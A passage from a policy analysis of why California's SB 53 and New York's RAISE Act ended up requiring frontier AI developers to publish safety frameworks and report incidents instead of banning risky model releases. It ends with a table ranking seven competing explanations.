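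These decisions would have been a good reason to avoid disclosure rules. A release ban restricts what a company does with its model without requiring it to publish anything. A ban still carries some constitutional risk, since someone who wants to publish a model's weights could argue that doing so is speech. Both decisions came before Newsom's veto, but his message mentions neither. A governor worried mainly about compelled speech would have found SB 53, which consists largely of publication duties, at least as troubling as SB 1047.

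Legal caution may still have influenced what companies must disclose. Lawmakers removed SB 53's requirement to publish reasons for a release, which come close to opinions, but kept the requirement to publish summaries of test results, which are easier to defend as facts. No lawmaker appears to have cited legal caution as the reason for the change.

### Turning company practice into law

Frameworks were also the easiest thing to legislate, because the companies had already written them. The legislative findings in SB 53's July text noted that developers "have already voluntarily committed" to safety protocols and to releasing the results of risk assessments. Legislators could cite those documents as evidence that the duties were feasible, and companies that had published them could hardly argue otherwise.

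Bores told Transformer that he wrote the RAISE Act because companies were not living up to the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House. He said they were skipping safety checks and releasing models without public safety reports. By his account, the law was meant to turn those promises into legal requirements.

OpenAI and Anthropic had not only published frameworks but also named points at which they would stop work. Legislators who wanted to copy industry practice could therefore have required every developer to set its own stopping point. Someone decided to copy the publication requirement and leave out the stopping point.

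SB 1047 also failed despite resembling existing practice. Most of the AI companies it would have covered had major reservations about it, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Existing practice therefore explains why an alternative was ready when the bans failed, but does little to explain why they failed.

### Disclosure as a first stage

Supporters of the enacted laws often describe them as a beginning. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bommasani and colleagues wanted disclosure and incident reports to inform later policy. Bores told Route Fifty that New York had proved SB 53 was "merely a first step".

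Parts of the laws are consistent with this. Officials in both states must recommend updates, and DIGIT can add reporting requirements without new legislation. Sponsors in New York introduced a stronger bill within a year of Hochul's signature.

However, this view doesn't explain why the bans disappeared, because both legislatures began with the stronger rule and ended with the weaker one. Bores made his remark on the day he accepted a deal that removed his own ban, so he had good reason to present the deal as progress. Neither enacted law sets a date or a test result that would trigger stronger duties. SB 53 once included a second stage, with audits due in 2030, but legislators deleted it.

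They also reduced the evidence that the first stage would collect. A state that mainly wanted to learn about dangerous models would have kept the duty to report stolen weights and newly crossed danger thresholds. The expert group seems to have sincerely intended a first stage, and some legislators probably did too, but the final texts only partly follow that plan.

### Ranking the explanations

| Rank | Explanation | The missing pass mark | The lost release bans |
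|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Governors and industry | Explains a little | Explains most of it |
| 2 | Immature tests | Explains most of it | Gave the governors a reason |
| 3 | Existing company practice | Explains some of it | Supplied the alternative |
| 4 | Disclosure as a first stage | Explains some of it | Made the loss easier to accept |
| 5 | No suitable agency | Explains some of it | Explains very little |
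| 6 | Federal pressure | Explains nothing | May have influenced Hochul |
| 7 | First Amendment risk | Explains very little | Mostly favours a ban over disclosure |

The governors' decisions are well established as the main reason published frameworks and incident reports prevailed, because Newsom's veto and Hochul's rewrite are on the public record. The industry's influence is much less certain. New York's negotiations took place in private, and nobody has published evidence that a particular company persuaded either governor to reject a ban.

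The immaturity of tests would be the main explanation if the question were why no bill set a pass mark. It would also matter more if doubts about testing changed Newsom's mind in 2024. They may have, since he asked for more science both in his veto message and in his instructions to the expert group. Such doubts are less likely to have swayed Hochul, whose stated objections were that the bill was not specific enough and that New York should match California.

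The middle rankings are little more than an informed guess, because company practice, the hope of later rules and the lack of an agency all made disclosure more attractive at the same time. The bottom two rankings are more certain, because federal pressure came too late to affect California's veto, and the First Amendment decisions threatened the kind of law that both states eventually passed.
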